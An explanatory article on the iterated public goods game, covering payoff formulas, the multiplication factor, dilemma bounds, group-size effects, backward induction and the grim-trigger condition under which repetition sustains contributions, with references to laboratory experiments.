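# The iterated public goods game: payoffs, the multiplication factor and when cooperation can last

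## The problem the game describes

The iterated public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits them all. Game theorists use it to calculate when self-interested people would keep contributing, and experimenters use it to observe what people actually do. "Iterated" means that the same people face the same choice repeatedly.

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the experiments, describes a single round with four students who each receive $5. Without talking, each student puts any amount from $0 to $5 into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and pays a quarter of it to each student, regardless of how much that student put in. If all four give everything, the $20 becomes $40 and each goes home with $10, compared with $5 if nobody gives.

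Suppose three of the four students put in their full $5 and the fourth keeps hers. The pool of $15 doubles to $30, which is split equally, so each student receives $7.50. The three contributors leave with that amount, while the fourth leaves with $12.50 because she also kept her $5.

She would have ended up with more by keeping her money in every other case too. Each dollar she contributes becomes two, of which she gets back a quarter, or 50 cents, and the other three players get $1.50. Giving the full $5 therefore costs her a net $2.50, whatever the others give.

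### Terms

The $5 is each player's endowment, the doubling is a multiplication factor (r) of 2, and the group size (N) is 4. For each dollar a player contributes, she gets back r/N dollars, here 0.5. Economists call this ratio the marginal per capita return (MPCR).

Keeping the money is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays a player more than any alternative, whatever the others choose. When everyone keeps their money, the group is in an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A student who switched to giving while the other three kept their money would drop from $5 to $2.50. This equilibrium is still worse for all four students than if everyone gave, which would leave each of them with $10.

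The psychologist Robyn Dawes defined a social dilemma in *Social Dilemmas* (1980) as a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. One of his examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon. A resident who leaves the car at home hardly changes the air and has to cycle through everyone else's exhaust, so each resident is better off driving, even though all are worse off when everyone drives.

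Dominance here concerns money or other outward payoffs. A student who cares what the other three take home, or who would feel ashamed of keeping her $5, may well prefer to give. Dawes separated payoffs, which define the dilemma, from utilities, which determine what a person chooses. So a player who contributes in the laboratory has not necessarily misunderstood the rules.

In economics, a public good has two properties. Once it exists, nobody can easily stop others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves as much for everybody else. Street lighting and clean air are the usual examples. The pool in the game has the first property, since the student who gave nothing receives the same share as the rest. It has the second only while the group stays the same size, because a fifth student who joined and gave nothing would reduce everyone's share.

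Free riding means keeping one's endowment while sharing in what others contribute. In the all-or-nothing version of the game, where a player gives her whole endowment or none of it, game theorists also call this defecting. "Free riding" describes the student with $12.50 better than it describes four students who all keep their money, because those four have no contributions to share in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats both cases as the same problem and the second as its stronger form.

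In a one-shot game the players meet for only one round. In a repeated game a player can base today's contribution on what happened yesterday, so keeping the money may lower her later payoffs. How much it lowers them depends on how likely the game is to continue, which game theorists express as the continuation probability (δ), the chance that another round follows the present one. With δ at 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, but no player ever knows that she is in the last one. If everyone knew which round was final, keeping the money would be dominant in that round, as in the one-shot game, and self-interested players who foresaw this would have no reason to contribute in the round before it, or in any earlier round. Mathematically δ works like a discount factor, the weight a player puts on a payoff one round away, so a high value can represent patience as well as a game that is likely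 to continue.

### Where the model came from

David Hume wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand people could hardly do so, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed an assumption common among social scientists of the early twentieth century, that people with a shared interest would act on it much as a single person acts on her own. Even if every member of a group would gain from reaching its goal, each may have no reason to work for it. A member who contributes bears the whole burden of her effort but receives only a small share of the benefit it produces, and she benefits from the others' efforts whether or not she contributes. Olson concluded that a large group will not act in its common interest, even when its members agree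 completely on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing. A union offers such a reward when it sells its members cheap insurance.

Olson made an exception for small groups, where some members may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group. In the students' game, a larger group reduces each contributor's return. If the experimenter still doubles the pool but a hundred people share it, a contributor gets back two cents on the dollar instead of fifty. People may not respond to this as Olson expected. When Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested groups of this size with this return in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, players contributed about a third of their endowments in the first round.

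Olson argued mostly in prose, and Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin, of the "tragedy of the commons") linked his argument to game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950, two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, showed that Olson's problem is this game with n players, at least for groups in which no member would gain enough from the good to provide it alone.

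Hardin also proved a more hopeful result: the outcome in which everyone pays and everyone benefits would win an election against any other outcome of the game. Among the four students, "all give" would beat "three give and one keeps" by three votes to one. It would beat "two give and two keep" by two votes to none, because the two who keep their money take home $10 either way and have no reason to vote against it. The students would elect full contribution if they could vote, but when they decide separately, each has a reason to keep her $5.

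Neither author had much evidence about how people behave in this situation. Peter Bohm had made an early attempt to gather some in Stockholm in 1969, asking people what they would pay to watch an unreleased television comedy under several rules about who would have to pay. He found little sign that people understated their interest to save money. But as Ledyard pointed out, Bohm could not know what the programme was worth to anyone, so he could not tell honest answers from careless ones.

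Later experimenters avoided this problem by fixing the value of the good in cash. In 1977 Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee put strangers into groups of up to eight and had each of them privately mark a card with an X or an O. Ledyard worked out that this was equivalent to a public goods game. A player who marked the cooperative O in effect spent $9.50 to give $1.50 to every member of a full group, herself included, a return per token of about 0.16. The share of players who cooperated was 31% when they could not discuss the choice beforehand and 72% when they could.

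Marwell and Ames ran the first systematic research programme on the question. By telephone and post, they had high school students divide tokens between a private account, which paid one cent per token, and a group account. In the study they published in 1979, the students put about 57% of the tokens into the group account. The design was flawed because the group's earnings jumped at one threshold (from $54 to $320 in the larger groups). A student who expected the total to fall just short would have gained by contributing, so keeping every token was no longer the dominant strategy. Marwell and Ames removed the jump in a second study and still found contributions of about 51%.

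Economists who had expected almost no contributions suspected that something was wrong with the experiments. Two teams looked for conditions under which free riding would appear, mainly by having players repeat the decision. In the version by Isaac, McCue and Plott, first-round contributions were much like those in Marwell and Ames, but by the fifth round the group was earning only 9% of the possible gain. In 1984, Isaac, Walker and Thomas combined these elements in what became the usual laboratory form. Groups of four or ten people sat at computer terminals for ten rounds, a number they knew in advance. Each token a player kept paid that player one cent, and each token contributed paid a fixed amount to every member. Isaac, Walker and Thomas were also the first to treat the return per token as a separate variable, comparing 0.3 with 0.75.

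### Why researchers settled on this game

Much of the game's appeal is its simplicity. Four numbers define it: the group size, the endowment, the multiplication factor, and either the number of rounds or the chance of another round. The experimenter records only how much each person gives. That amount can be anything from nothing to the full endowment, so players can cooperate to different degrees, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma they can only cooperate or defect.

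Ledyard gave a further reason by comparing the game with experimental markets. If a trader in a laboratory auction makes a mistake, another trader takes advantage of it, and the market performs about as well as before. Market results are therefore tidy but reveal little about individual traders. In a public goods game, each player's choice affects all the others and nobody can easily correct it, so differences in behaviour show up in the totals. Ledyard thought these games were the simplest setting for detecting such differences in groups.

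The same sensitivity makes the game hard to control. Ledyard counted at least twelve decisions in designing the simple round with the envelopes, including the number and sex of the students, whether they sit face to face and whether the experimenter pays them in public. For each of the twelve, at least one researcher had found a significant effect on contributions. Even with only two options for each decision, there are 4,096 possible designs, a good reason to distrust any comparison between experiments that differ in more than one respect.

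The early one-shot experiments established that total contributions in this position fall between the economists' forecast of zero and the forecast that group loyalty or altruism would lead everyone to give the full $5. Out of the $20 that the four students could contribute, Ledyard would expect a total of $8 to $12, with some students giving everything and some nothing.

### From two players to many

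Most of what people know about repeated cooperation comes from two-player games. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Robert Axelrod invited colleagues in 1979 to submit computer strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner among 14 entries was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 participants. The strategy works because it punishes a partner who defects, and rewards one who returns to cooperation, without affecting anyone else.

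In a group, a player cannot retaliate against the free rider alone. Suppose the four students play again after the round in which one of them kept her $5, and one of the three contributors responds by keeping hers. Each of the other three students then receives $2.50 less. Two of them had done nothing wrong, so only a third of the total loss falls on the free rider. In a group of ten, it would be a ninth. The retaliator, like any free rider, earns $2.50 more in that round than if she had contributed.

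The envelopes make matters worse because the students learn only the total, not who gave what. The two remaining contributors therefore cannot tell a reprisal from a second case of free riding. If they also withhold their money, contributions collapse even though only one of the four set out to exploit the others. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, attribute the usual decline of cooperation in groups of three or more to players' inability to target only the non-contributors when they reciprocate. This explanation is plausible, but there are others.

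Dawes had made much the same distinction in 1980. In the two-person game, the harm from defection falls entirely on one known person, neither player can act anonymously, and each can reward or punish the other with her next move. Dawes considered these features so atypical of social dilemmas that he left the two-person experiments, perhaps more than a thousand of them, out of his review. He acknowledged that players in groups of three or four might still influence one another a little.

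An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* contrasts a car for sale with clean air. If a buyer tries to get the car without paying the $5,000 price, the seller keeps it. If some members of a large group stop paying for clean air, the others can deny it to them only by breathing dirtier air themselves.

Repetition can still help a group cooperate, because a threat can work without singling anyone out. Under a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, all the players contribute until anyone fails to, and then they never contribute again. A free rider then stands to lose everything she would have received from the pool in later rounds. The threat is crude because everyone else loses this too, and a single slip sets it off. Whether it deters anyone depends on how likely those later rounds are.

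### The order of work

Using the game involves several steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. An analyst first writes down the payoffs and checks that they form a dilemma, since contributing is profitable in itself if the contributor's return per token is above 1. Next she calculates whether repetition can sustain contributions at a given continuation probability. Even if cooperation is possible, she still has to judge whether players who are unsure of one another's strategies will risk contributing. That judgement bears on the choice of strategy, which has to cope with honest mistakes as well as free riders, and on how much one player can influence what the others earn.

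A researcher running the game with real participants must set the multiplication factor and the group size, run the rounds and, if contributions decline, try to restore them with punishment, rewards or smaller side games. The last step is to check whether a real problem fits the model, though a quick check at the start can save a lot of work. For example, where there is no police force, a resident may benefit from joining a neighbourhood patrol as long as few others have joined. In that case staying at home is no longer a dominant strategy, so the model does not fit.

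## Writing the payoffs and checking that they form a dilemma

A player's payoff in a single round is what she keeps plus her share of the pool. If e is her endowment, c her own contribution and C the sum of everyone's contributions, including hers, then

payoff = e − c + (r/N) × C

In the round where one student kept her $5 and the other three gave theirs, C is $15. The formula gives her 5 − 0 + 0.5 × 15 = $12.50 and each contributor 5 − 5 + 0.5 × 15 = $7.50.

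A player's own contribution appears in the formula twice, once with a minus sign and once inside C. If she gives one more token, she keeps 1 less and her share of the pool grows by r/N, so her payoff falls by 1 − r/N. This amount doesn't depend on what the other players contribute, which is why free riding can be a dominant strategy.

The group's total payoff is N × e + (r − 1) × C, because the N players together start with N × e, contribute C and get r × C back from the pool. Each contributed token therefore raises the total by r − 1, which is 1 in the students' game.

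The game is a dilemma only if contributing brings both a private loss and a common gain. The loss, 1 − r/N, is positive only if r is below N, and the gain, r − 1, is positive only if r is above 1.

### At the bounds and beyond them

When r is below 1, the pool returns less than people put in. At r = 0.8, four students who each gave $5 would each get $4 back, so they have no reason to contribute, individually or as a group. When r is exactly 1, a student who gives a dollar gets 25 cents back and the other three get 25 cents each, so the group is no richer.

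At the upper bound, where r equals N, each contributed token returns one token to every player, including the contributor. Contributing leaves her own payoff unchanged, so a self-interested player is indifferent, and any combination of contributions is an equilibrium, including no contributions at all. When r exceeds N, a player gets back more than one token for each token she contributes, so contributing is the dominant strategy. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, exclude values of r below 1 because contributing has no social benefit there, and values above N because contributing is always in a player's own interest.

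*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of games played on networks, gives a different upper bound, putting r between 1 and N − 1. This is stricter than necessary. With two players it would leave no possible value of r, although the same review correctly treats the two-player case as a dilemma.

Between 1 and N the dilemma can be severe or almost trivial. With four players and r = 1.1, a token costs its owner 0.725 and the group gains only 0.1. With r = 3.9 it costs her 0.025 and the group gains 2.9. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) combines the two quantities into one number by dividing the cost by the gain:

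(1 − r/N) / (r − 1)

This is the weight a player would have to put on the group's total payoff, in addition to her own, for contributing to stop being a loss to her. It is 7.25 when r is 1.1, 0.5 in the students' game, and less than 0.01 when r is 3.9.

This assumes that a token the player keeps is worth 1 to her. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define the marginal per capita return more generally, as what a player earns from putting a token in the pool divided by what she would earn from keeping it. Suppose the pool pays each member half a cent per token. If a kept token earns one cent, the marginal per capita return is 0.5 and free riding is dominant. If a kept token earns only 0.4 cents, the marginal per capita return is 1.25 and there is no dilemma. Someone modelling a real case therefore has to put a value on the other uses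 of people's time or money before calculating r.

### The running example

The remaining calculations use the simplest version of the students' game. Each of the four players has an endowment of 1 unit, equivalent to the students' $5, and contributes either all of it or none. The multiplication factor is 2.

Four players with two options each can produce 16 outcomes. Eight numbers describe the whole game, because a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and on how many of the others contribute. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) uses the same form, with an endowment of 1 and r between 1 and N.

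| Other players who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she free rides | Advantage of free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Free riding pays 0.5 more than contributing in every row, which is the cost 1 − r/N. But each player gets 2 if all four contribute (bottom row) and 1 if nobody does (top row). The group's total rises by 1 with each contributor, from 4 to 8.

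The table also helps to avoid the common mistake of testing for a dilemma by comparing the earnings of different players in the same group. The correct test compares what one player would get from each of her two options, with the others' choices held fixed. In a group with three contributors and one free rider, the contributors get 1.5 each and the free rider gets 2.5. She is ahead of them by 1, but she gains only 0.5 by free riding instead of contributing. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that within any mixed group free riders earn more than contributors by the full amount of a contribution, however large r is. The gap exists even when there is no dilemma. At r = 5, three contributors would get 3.75 each and the free rider 4.75, but she would have got 5 by contributing.

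### How many contributors it takes

A player who contributes alone gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 she would get if nobody contributed. When m players contribute, each contributor gets r × m/N. This exceeds 1, the payoff when nobody contributes, only if m is greater than N/r.

In the running example N/r is 2. Two contributors get exactly 1 each, so they gain nothing, while three get 1.5 each. Where N/r is not a whole number, it has to be rounded up. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual laboratory values as four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, which makes N/r 2.5. Two full contributors would each end up with 16 tokens, fewer than the 20 they started with, but three would each have 24.

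Economists sometimes state this threshold as a share of the group. Weimann and colleagues discuss it as the "minimal profitable coalition", a term they take from Davis and Holt for the smallest percentage of members who must contribute for the contributors to do at least as well as when nobody does. The share is 1/r, or 50% in the running example. Two of the four players are enough because the contributors only have to break even.

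If players can give part of their endowments, the amount they give matters more than the number of contributors. Isaac, Walker and Williams calculated that for a player to get back what she gave, the others must together contribute (1 − r/N)/(r/N) tokens for each of hers. In a group of four with r/N at 0.5, the other three must together match her contribution, so each gives a third of a token for every token of hers. Each must give about 0.78 of a token when r/N is 0.3, and only about 0.11 when it is 0.75.

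Even when the threshold is reached, a player does better in a single round by not contributing. Any one of three contributors could withdraw and get 2 instead of 1.5. The threshold measures how many people a would-be contributor has to count on, which matters once the game repeats and players can respond to one another.

### All or nothing, or any amount

A modeller has to decide whether players may contribute part of their endowments, but the choice doesn't affect the prediction for a single round between self-interested players. Each token contributed changes its owner's payoff by the same amount, so if giving one token is a loss, giving ten loses ten times as much, and the best contribution is zero. Payoffs also change in proportion to the amounts contributed. If the other three players in the running example each give half of their endowments, a free rider gets 1.75 and a full contributor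 gets 1.25, so the difference is still 0.5.

The all-or-nothing version is much easier to analyse over many rounds. A strategy has to specify a response to every possible situation. If a player considers only her own last choice and how many of the three others contributed in that round, there are eight situations. If each player can instead give any whole number of tokens up to 20, and she tracks what each one gave, there are thousands. The all-or-nothing version also spares the modeller from deciding what counts as a defection. When partial contributions are allowed and a player who gave 20 tokens last round now gives 17, the others might see a betrayal or just a minor reduction.

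The disadvantage of an all-or-nothing model is that real players who can give any amount often choose something in between. In Isaac and colleagues' 100-person groups, first-round contributions were spread over the whole range instead of clustering at nothing and everything. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran repeated games in groups of two to nine and found that letting players choose intermediate levels strongly reduced cooperation. This is surprising because a player who can start with a small contribution risks less. They suggest that the intermediate levels led conflicts to escalate. Results from an all-or-nothing model therefore need checking before they are applied to experiments that allow intermediate contributions.

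In some models a contribution is a behaviour rather than a number. Hughes and his co-authors at Google DeepMind studied people and artificial agents in a video game called Clean Up, where five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and a player cannot pick apples while cleaning the river. Her contribution depends on how long and how skilfully she cleans. Because the game has no r to compare with 1 and N, the researchers checked for a dilemma by working out the rewards of players who clean as well as eat and of players who only eat. Anyone who builds a simulation can do the same by varying one player's behaviour while holding the others' fixed, then comparing a group in which everyone contributes with one in which nobody does.

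### What happens when the group grows

To study how group size affects collective action, a modeller must decide what happens to r when more people join. She can assume a good for which r stays fixed, so the return per token falls as N rises, or one for which r/N stays fixed, so r rises in proportion to N.

Holding r fixed suits a benefit that people divide among themselves, such as money or a harvest. The pool produces the same amount per token no matter how many people share it, so each newcomer reduces everyone else's portion. Isaac and colleagues call this crowding. Holding r/N fixed suits a benefit that each person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a flood warning. A warning that reaches 40 households is worth as much to each of them as one that reaches four, so the same effort produces ten times the total benefit.

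Xu, Cadsby and colleagues used both versions in one experiment in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (2011). Their groups of four had a factor of 1.6 and a return per token of 0.4. They kept the return at 0.4 for half of their groups of 40, which raised the factor to 16. They kept the factor at 1.6 for the other half, which lowered the return to 0.04.

Applying the same two extensions to the running example gives these figures:

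| | Return per token | Cost of contributing | Gain to each player if all contribute instead of none | Contributors needed to do better than universal free riding | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, r = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 40 players, r = 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 21 | 0.95 |
| 40 players, r = 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19 | 3 | 0.03 |

With r fixed, the larger group has a harder problem. Contributing costs almost the whole endowment, and more than half of the group must take part before contributors end up with more than they started with. With r/N fixed, the larger group's problem looks easier, since three contributors out of 40 are enough and full cooperation would multiply everyone's income by 20. Olson's argument that large groups fail relies on the individual's return becoming small, so it applies to the fixed-r version. If a modeller finds that cooperation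 falls or rises with group size, the choice to fix r or r/N may be the only reason.

Isaac and colleagues kept the return per token constant to isolate what they call a "pure numbers" effect. This fixes the cost of contributing a token, but the reward for full cooperation still grows with the group. Each of their players had 50 tokens a round, worth one cent each if kept. At a return of 0.3, full cooperation would have earned each player an extra 10 cents in a group of four and an extra $14.50 in a group of 100. Changing the group size always changes the return per token, r or both. Some group sizes cannot be compared at the same return, because a dilemma requires a return above 1/N. A return of 0.04 creates a dilemma among 100 people, where r is 4, but among eight people r would be 0.32 and the pool would pay back only 32% of what they put in.

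For the same reason, the return per token identifies a game only if the group size is also given. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) tested groups of three with factors from 1.1 to 2.5, which gave returns from 0.37 to 0.83. They observed that a fixed factor of 2.5 in groups of three to seven would cover roughly the same range. However, the games with the lowest returns would be very different. Full cooperation raises everyone's income by 10% with three players and a factor of 1.1, but by 150% with seven players and a factor of 2.5, even though the return is slightly lower, at 0.36.

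Martínez-Martínez and Normann took a third approach, designing their payoffs so that each of four outcomes paid the same in every group size: everyone cooperates, nobody does, one player alone defects, and one player alone cooperates. In the ordinary game, where r is fixed, the temptation to defect grows with the group. In the running example, a lone free rider gets 2.5 among four players and would get 2.95 among 40. To keep the cost divided by the gain at 0.5 among 40 players, r would have to rise from 2 to about 2.86. This design is a good way to test whether group size itself matters, although it is hard to think of a real good whose productivity would adjust to group size in this way.

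### Reading other people's notation

The term "marginal per capita return" has more than one meaning. Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, use it for r/N, as most economists do, while Hauert and McAvoy use it for r itself. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) uses R for the multiplication factor, G for the group size and r for R/G, which it calls the "reduced synergy factor". In that notation the running example has r = 0.5, and using this value as the multiplication factor in the payoff formula above would halve every contribution to the pool.

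In any dilemma of this kind, the multiplication factor is above 1 and the return per token is below 1, so a reader can tell which of the two a number is by checking whether it is above or below 1.

Some papers also leave out the endowment. Li and Hao, like Hauert and McAvoy, count only the share of the pool minus the cost of contributing, which lowers every payoff in the running example by 1. Universal free riding then gives each player 0, and full cooperation gives each player 1. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so the players' incentives do too, but the ratios change. Full cooperation doubles each player's income only if income includes the endowment.

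### Two players

With two players who either give everything or keep everything, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the payoffs for defecting while the other cooperates, for mutual cooperation, for mutual defection, and for cooperating while the other defects. In the public goods game with an endowment of 1, these are 1 + r/2, r, 1 and r/2. They fall in the required order exactly when r is between 1 and 2, which is the usual condition with N = 2.

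With two players, the running example's factor of 2 equals the upper bound, so contributing would not lower either player's own payoff. Reducing r to 1.5 restores the dilemma: a lone defector gets 1.75, two contributors get 1.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone contributor gets 0.75.

Not every prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game of this form. In the public goods game, defecting gains a player 1 − r/2 whether or not the other cooperates, a property known as "equal gains from switching". Martínez-Martínez and Normann used three sets of payoffs, one of which has this property. Its payoffs are 18, 14, 10 and 6, so defecting gains a player 4 in either case, and they correspond to a public goods game with r = 4/3 in different units. Another set has payoffs of 18, 14, 10 and 2. With these, defecting gains 4 against a cooperator but 8 against a defector, which no constant multiplication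 factor can reproduce.

Conversely, Hauert and McAvoy note that one round among N players is equivalent to each player meeting each of the others in a separate two-player game. In the running example, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises that of each of the other three by 0.5. The payoffs would be the same if she played three separate games and could give up a sixth of a unit in each to give her partner half a unit. But in the public goods game she makes one choice that applies to all three partners, so she cannot help two of them and refuse the third.

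## Calculating whether repetition can sustain contributions

A self-interested player contributes only if free riding now would reduce her payoffs in later rounds by enough to outweigh the immediate gain. How much it can reduce them depends on how the game ends.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose the four players in the running example know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nobody can respond later to what a player does in round 10, so all four keep their endowments, as they would in a one-shot game.

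In round 9, a player knows that the others will keep their endowments in round 10 whatever she does now, so she can't encourage them to contribute by contributing herself. Her choice affects only her payoff in round 9, which is 0.5 higher if she keeps her endowment. The same argument then applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1, which is called backward induction. Each player therefore ends the game with 10 units, half of the 20 that each would get if all four always contributed.

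A grim trigger cannot stop the process. If the other three players use it, a player who keeps her endowment only in round 10 earns 20.5 instead of 20. Once everyone expects no contributions in round 10, each player earns 19 in total if all contribute in the first nine rounds, but a player who stops one round early earns 19.5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so a longer game only adds steps.

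Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, gives the general result that, for any fixed number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing in every round. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are still in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points after a player has departed from the plan. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

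A known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to rule out contributions, even if players don't know exactly when the game will end. If a game might stop after any round but will certainly stop by round 50, nobody contributes in round 50, so nobody contributes in round 49 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A modeller who caps the number of rounds for convenience therefore changes the prediction if the players know about the cap.

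### When players suspect that others will reciprocate

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the others are self-interested, certain that the others are certain of this too, and so on. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a slight doubt can sustain cooperation through most of a long two-player game. Suppose Ben is self-interested, but Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that he can only play tit for tat. If Ben free rides after Anna has contributed, he reveals that he is self-interested, so backward induction applies and neither contributes again. While many rounds remain, Ben therefore does better to imitate tit for tat. Anna does better to contribute, since she gains from it whether Ben is a real tit-for-tat player or an imitator.

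Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any free riding has an upper limit, which depends on how much Anna doubts that Ben is self-interested but not on the length of the game. In the two-player public goods game with a factor of 1.5, by their formula, Ben imitates tit for tat as long as more than 2 + 5/q rounds remain, where q is the probability Anna assigns to Ben being a tit-for-tat player. With q at 0.1, that is 52 rounds, which is a small part of a 1,000-round game but longer than an entire ten-round game. They add that their limits are loose, so contributions may last longer than the formula guarantees. Even if Anna knows that Ben is self-interested, he still has a reason to imitate tit for tat as long as he isn't sure that she knows, and she has a reason to play along.

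Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the argument to any number of players. Their reciprocators always follow the grim trigger. Suppose each player in the running example has an independent probability p of being such a person. A self-interested player who free rides with v rounds left gets at most 2.5 now and 1 in each later round, or v + 1.5 in total. If she follows it too, she gets 2v when the other three are all reciprocators, which has probability p³. Otherwise she gets at least 0.5 now and 1 in each later round, or v − 0.5 in total. Following the grim trigger is therefore sure to be better on average when

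v > 2/p³ − 0.5

With four players, 16 remaining rounds are enough if p is 0.5, but the condition requires 2,000 if p is 0.1. For two players and a factor of 1.5, the same calculation with p at 0.1 gives 20. The difference arises because the proof relies on the case in which every other player is a reciprocator, and the chance of that drops from one in ten with a single partner to one in a thousand with three. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but a small chance that others are reciprocators seems to do much less to sustain contributions in a group than in a pair.

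Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a theorist can support practically any outcome that an endless game allows by choosing how the irrational players behave. Anyone who relies on this kind of explanation therefore needs separate evidence about how many reciprocators there are and what they do.

*Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2006) shows that contributions can also last when everyone knows who is self-interested and who reciprocates. Suppose a self-interested player in the running example has three partners who each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round. Contributing 1 unit costs her 0.5. In the next round, each partner gives a third of a unit more, which brings her 0.5. In the round after that, the partners respond to one another's increases, and she gets another 0.33. Contributing therefore pays if at least two more rounds will follow,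 breaks even if one will, and loses her 0.5 in the last round. So she stops contributing near the end, and her partners then give less too. The argument depends on reciprocators responding to contributions even when they know the motive is selfish, and Ambrus and Pathak acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether people do this.

Klumpp considers players who settle for slightly less than the best available payoff. Suppose players in the all-or-nothing game ignore any gain that averages 0.1 or less per remaining round. With five rounds left, one last act of free riding gains a player 0.5, or 0.1 per round, so the group can keep contributing up to that point. Ambrus and Pathak object that when players have only a few possible actions, a small tolerance produces cooperation only in very long games, and a large one cannot explain why cooperation breaks down at the end. In the running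 example, nobody would contribute in the last 49 rounds with a tolerance of 0.01, while everybody could contribute to the very end with a tolerance of 0.5. The objection is weaker if players can give any amount, as in Klumpp's own model, because they can then reduce their contributions gradually.

Doubt about the number of rounds can have the same effect as doubt about the players. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

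A group could also change the payoffs. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players accumulate a stake over the rounds and receive it at the end if they have cooperated. They therefore risk losing the stake if they defect in the last round, when there is otherwise no threat of punishment. In the running example, the stake would have to be worth at least 0.5 to each player in that round. The game must last long enough for the stake to reach the required size. The stake has to be larger if some players keep contributing after a defection, because the punishment is then milder.

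### When the ending is uncertain

Now suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ, so no round is certain to be the last. Economists often call such a game infinitely repeated, even though it will eventually end.

Let all N players use the grim trigger. As long as they all contribute, each gets r per round. A player who free rides gains 1 − r/N in that round. From the next round on nobody contributes, so she gets 1 instead of r and loses r − 1 per round. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of later rounds is therefore δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Free riding brings no net gain if

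1 − r/N ≤ (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving this for δ gives

δ ≥ (N − r) / (r(N − 1))

In the running example, the threshold is (4 − 2)/(2 × 3), or 1/3. At δ = 0.9, a player expects nine rounds after the present one. Contributing earns her an expected total of 20 units, compared with 2.5 + 9 = 11.5 for free riding. At δ = 0.3, she expects only 0.43 more rounds, and free riding earns slightly more than contributing, 2.93 units against 2.86.

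The same condition has a simpler form. Contributing costs a player 1 − r/N each round, and the other players' contributions bring her (N − 1) × r/N. A free rider saves the cost immediately but loses the benefit only from the next round on, so δ must be at least the cost divided by the benefit. In the running example, this ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with exactly these incentives. Groups of four students had five tokens each per round, and a token was worth $1 to a student who kept it. In one treatment the experimenters rolled a die after each round and stopped the game on a six, so δ was 5/6. Keeping a token gains a student 50 cents, but the expected loss is 83 cents in the next round alone and $5 over all later rounds. When three groups ran out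 of time, the experimenters changed their rule so that the game continued only on a one, which cut δ to 1/6, below the threshold of 1/3. Anderson and colleagues cite *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) for the general proof that full contribution can be an equilibrium.

A few checks confirm that the threshold is the right one:

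- Waiting does not help a free rider, because every round in which all have contributed so far looks the same to her.
- Giving a little less than the full amount does not help either. If players can give any amount, a shortfall of one token in 20 sets off the same punishment for a twentieth of the gain.
- The threat is credible, because once the others have stopped, a player who contributed alone would get 0.5 instead of 1. Nobody has a reason to depart from the punishment on her own.
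- No harsher punishment exists. A player can always secure 1 by keeping her endowment, so no other strategy could sustain full contribution at a lower δ.

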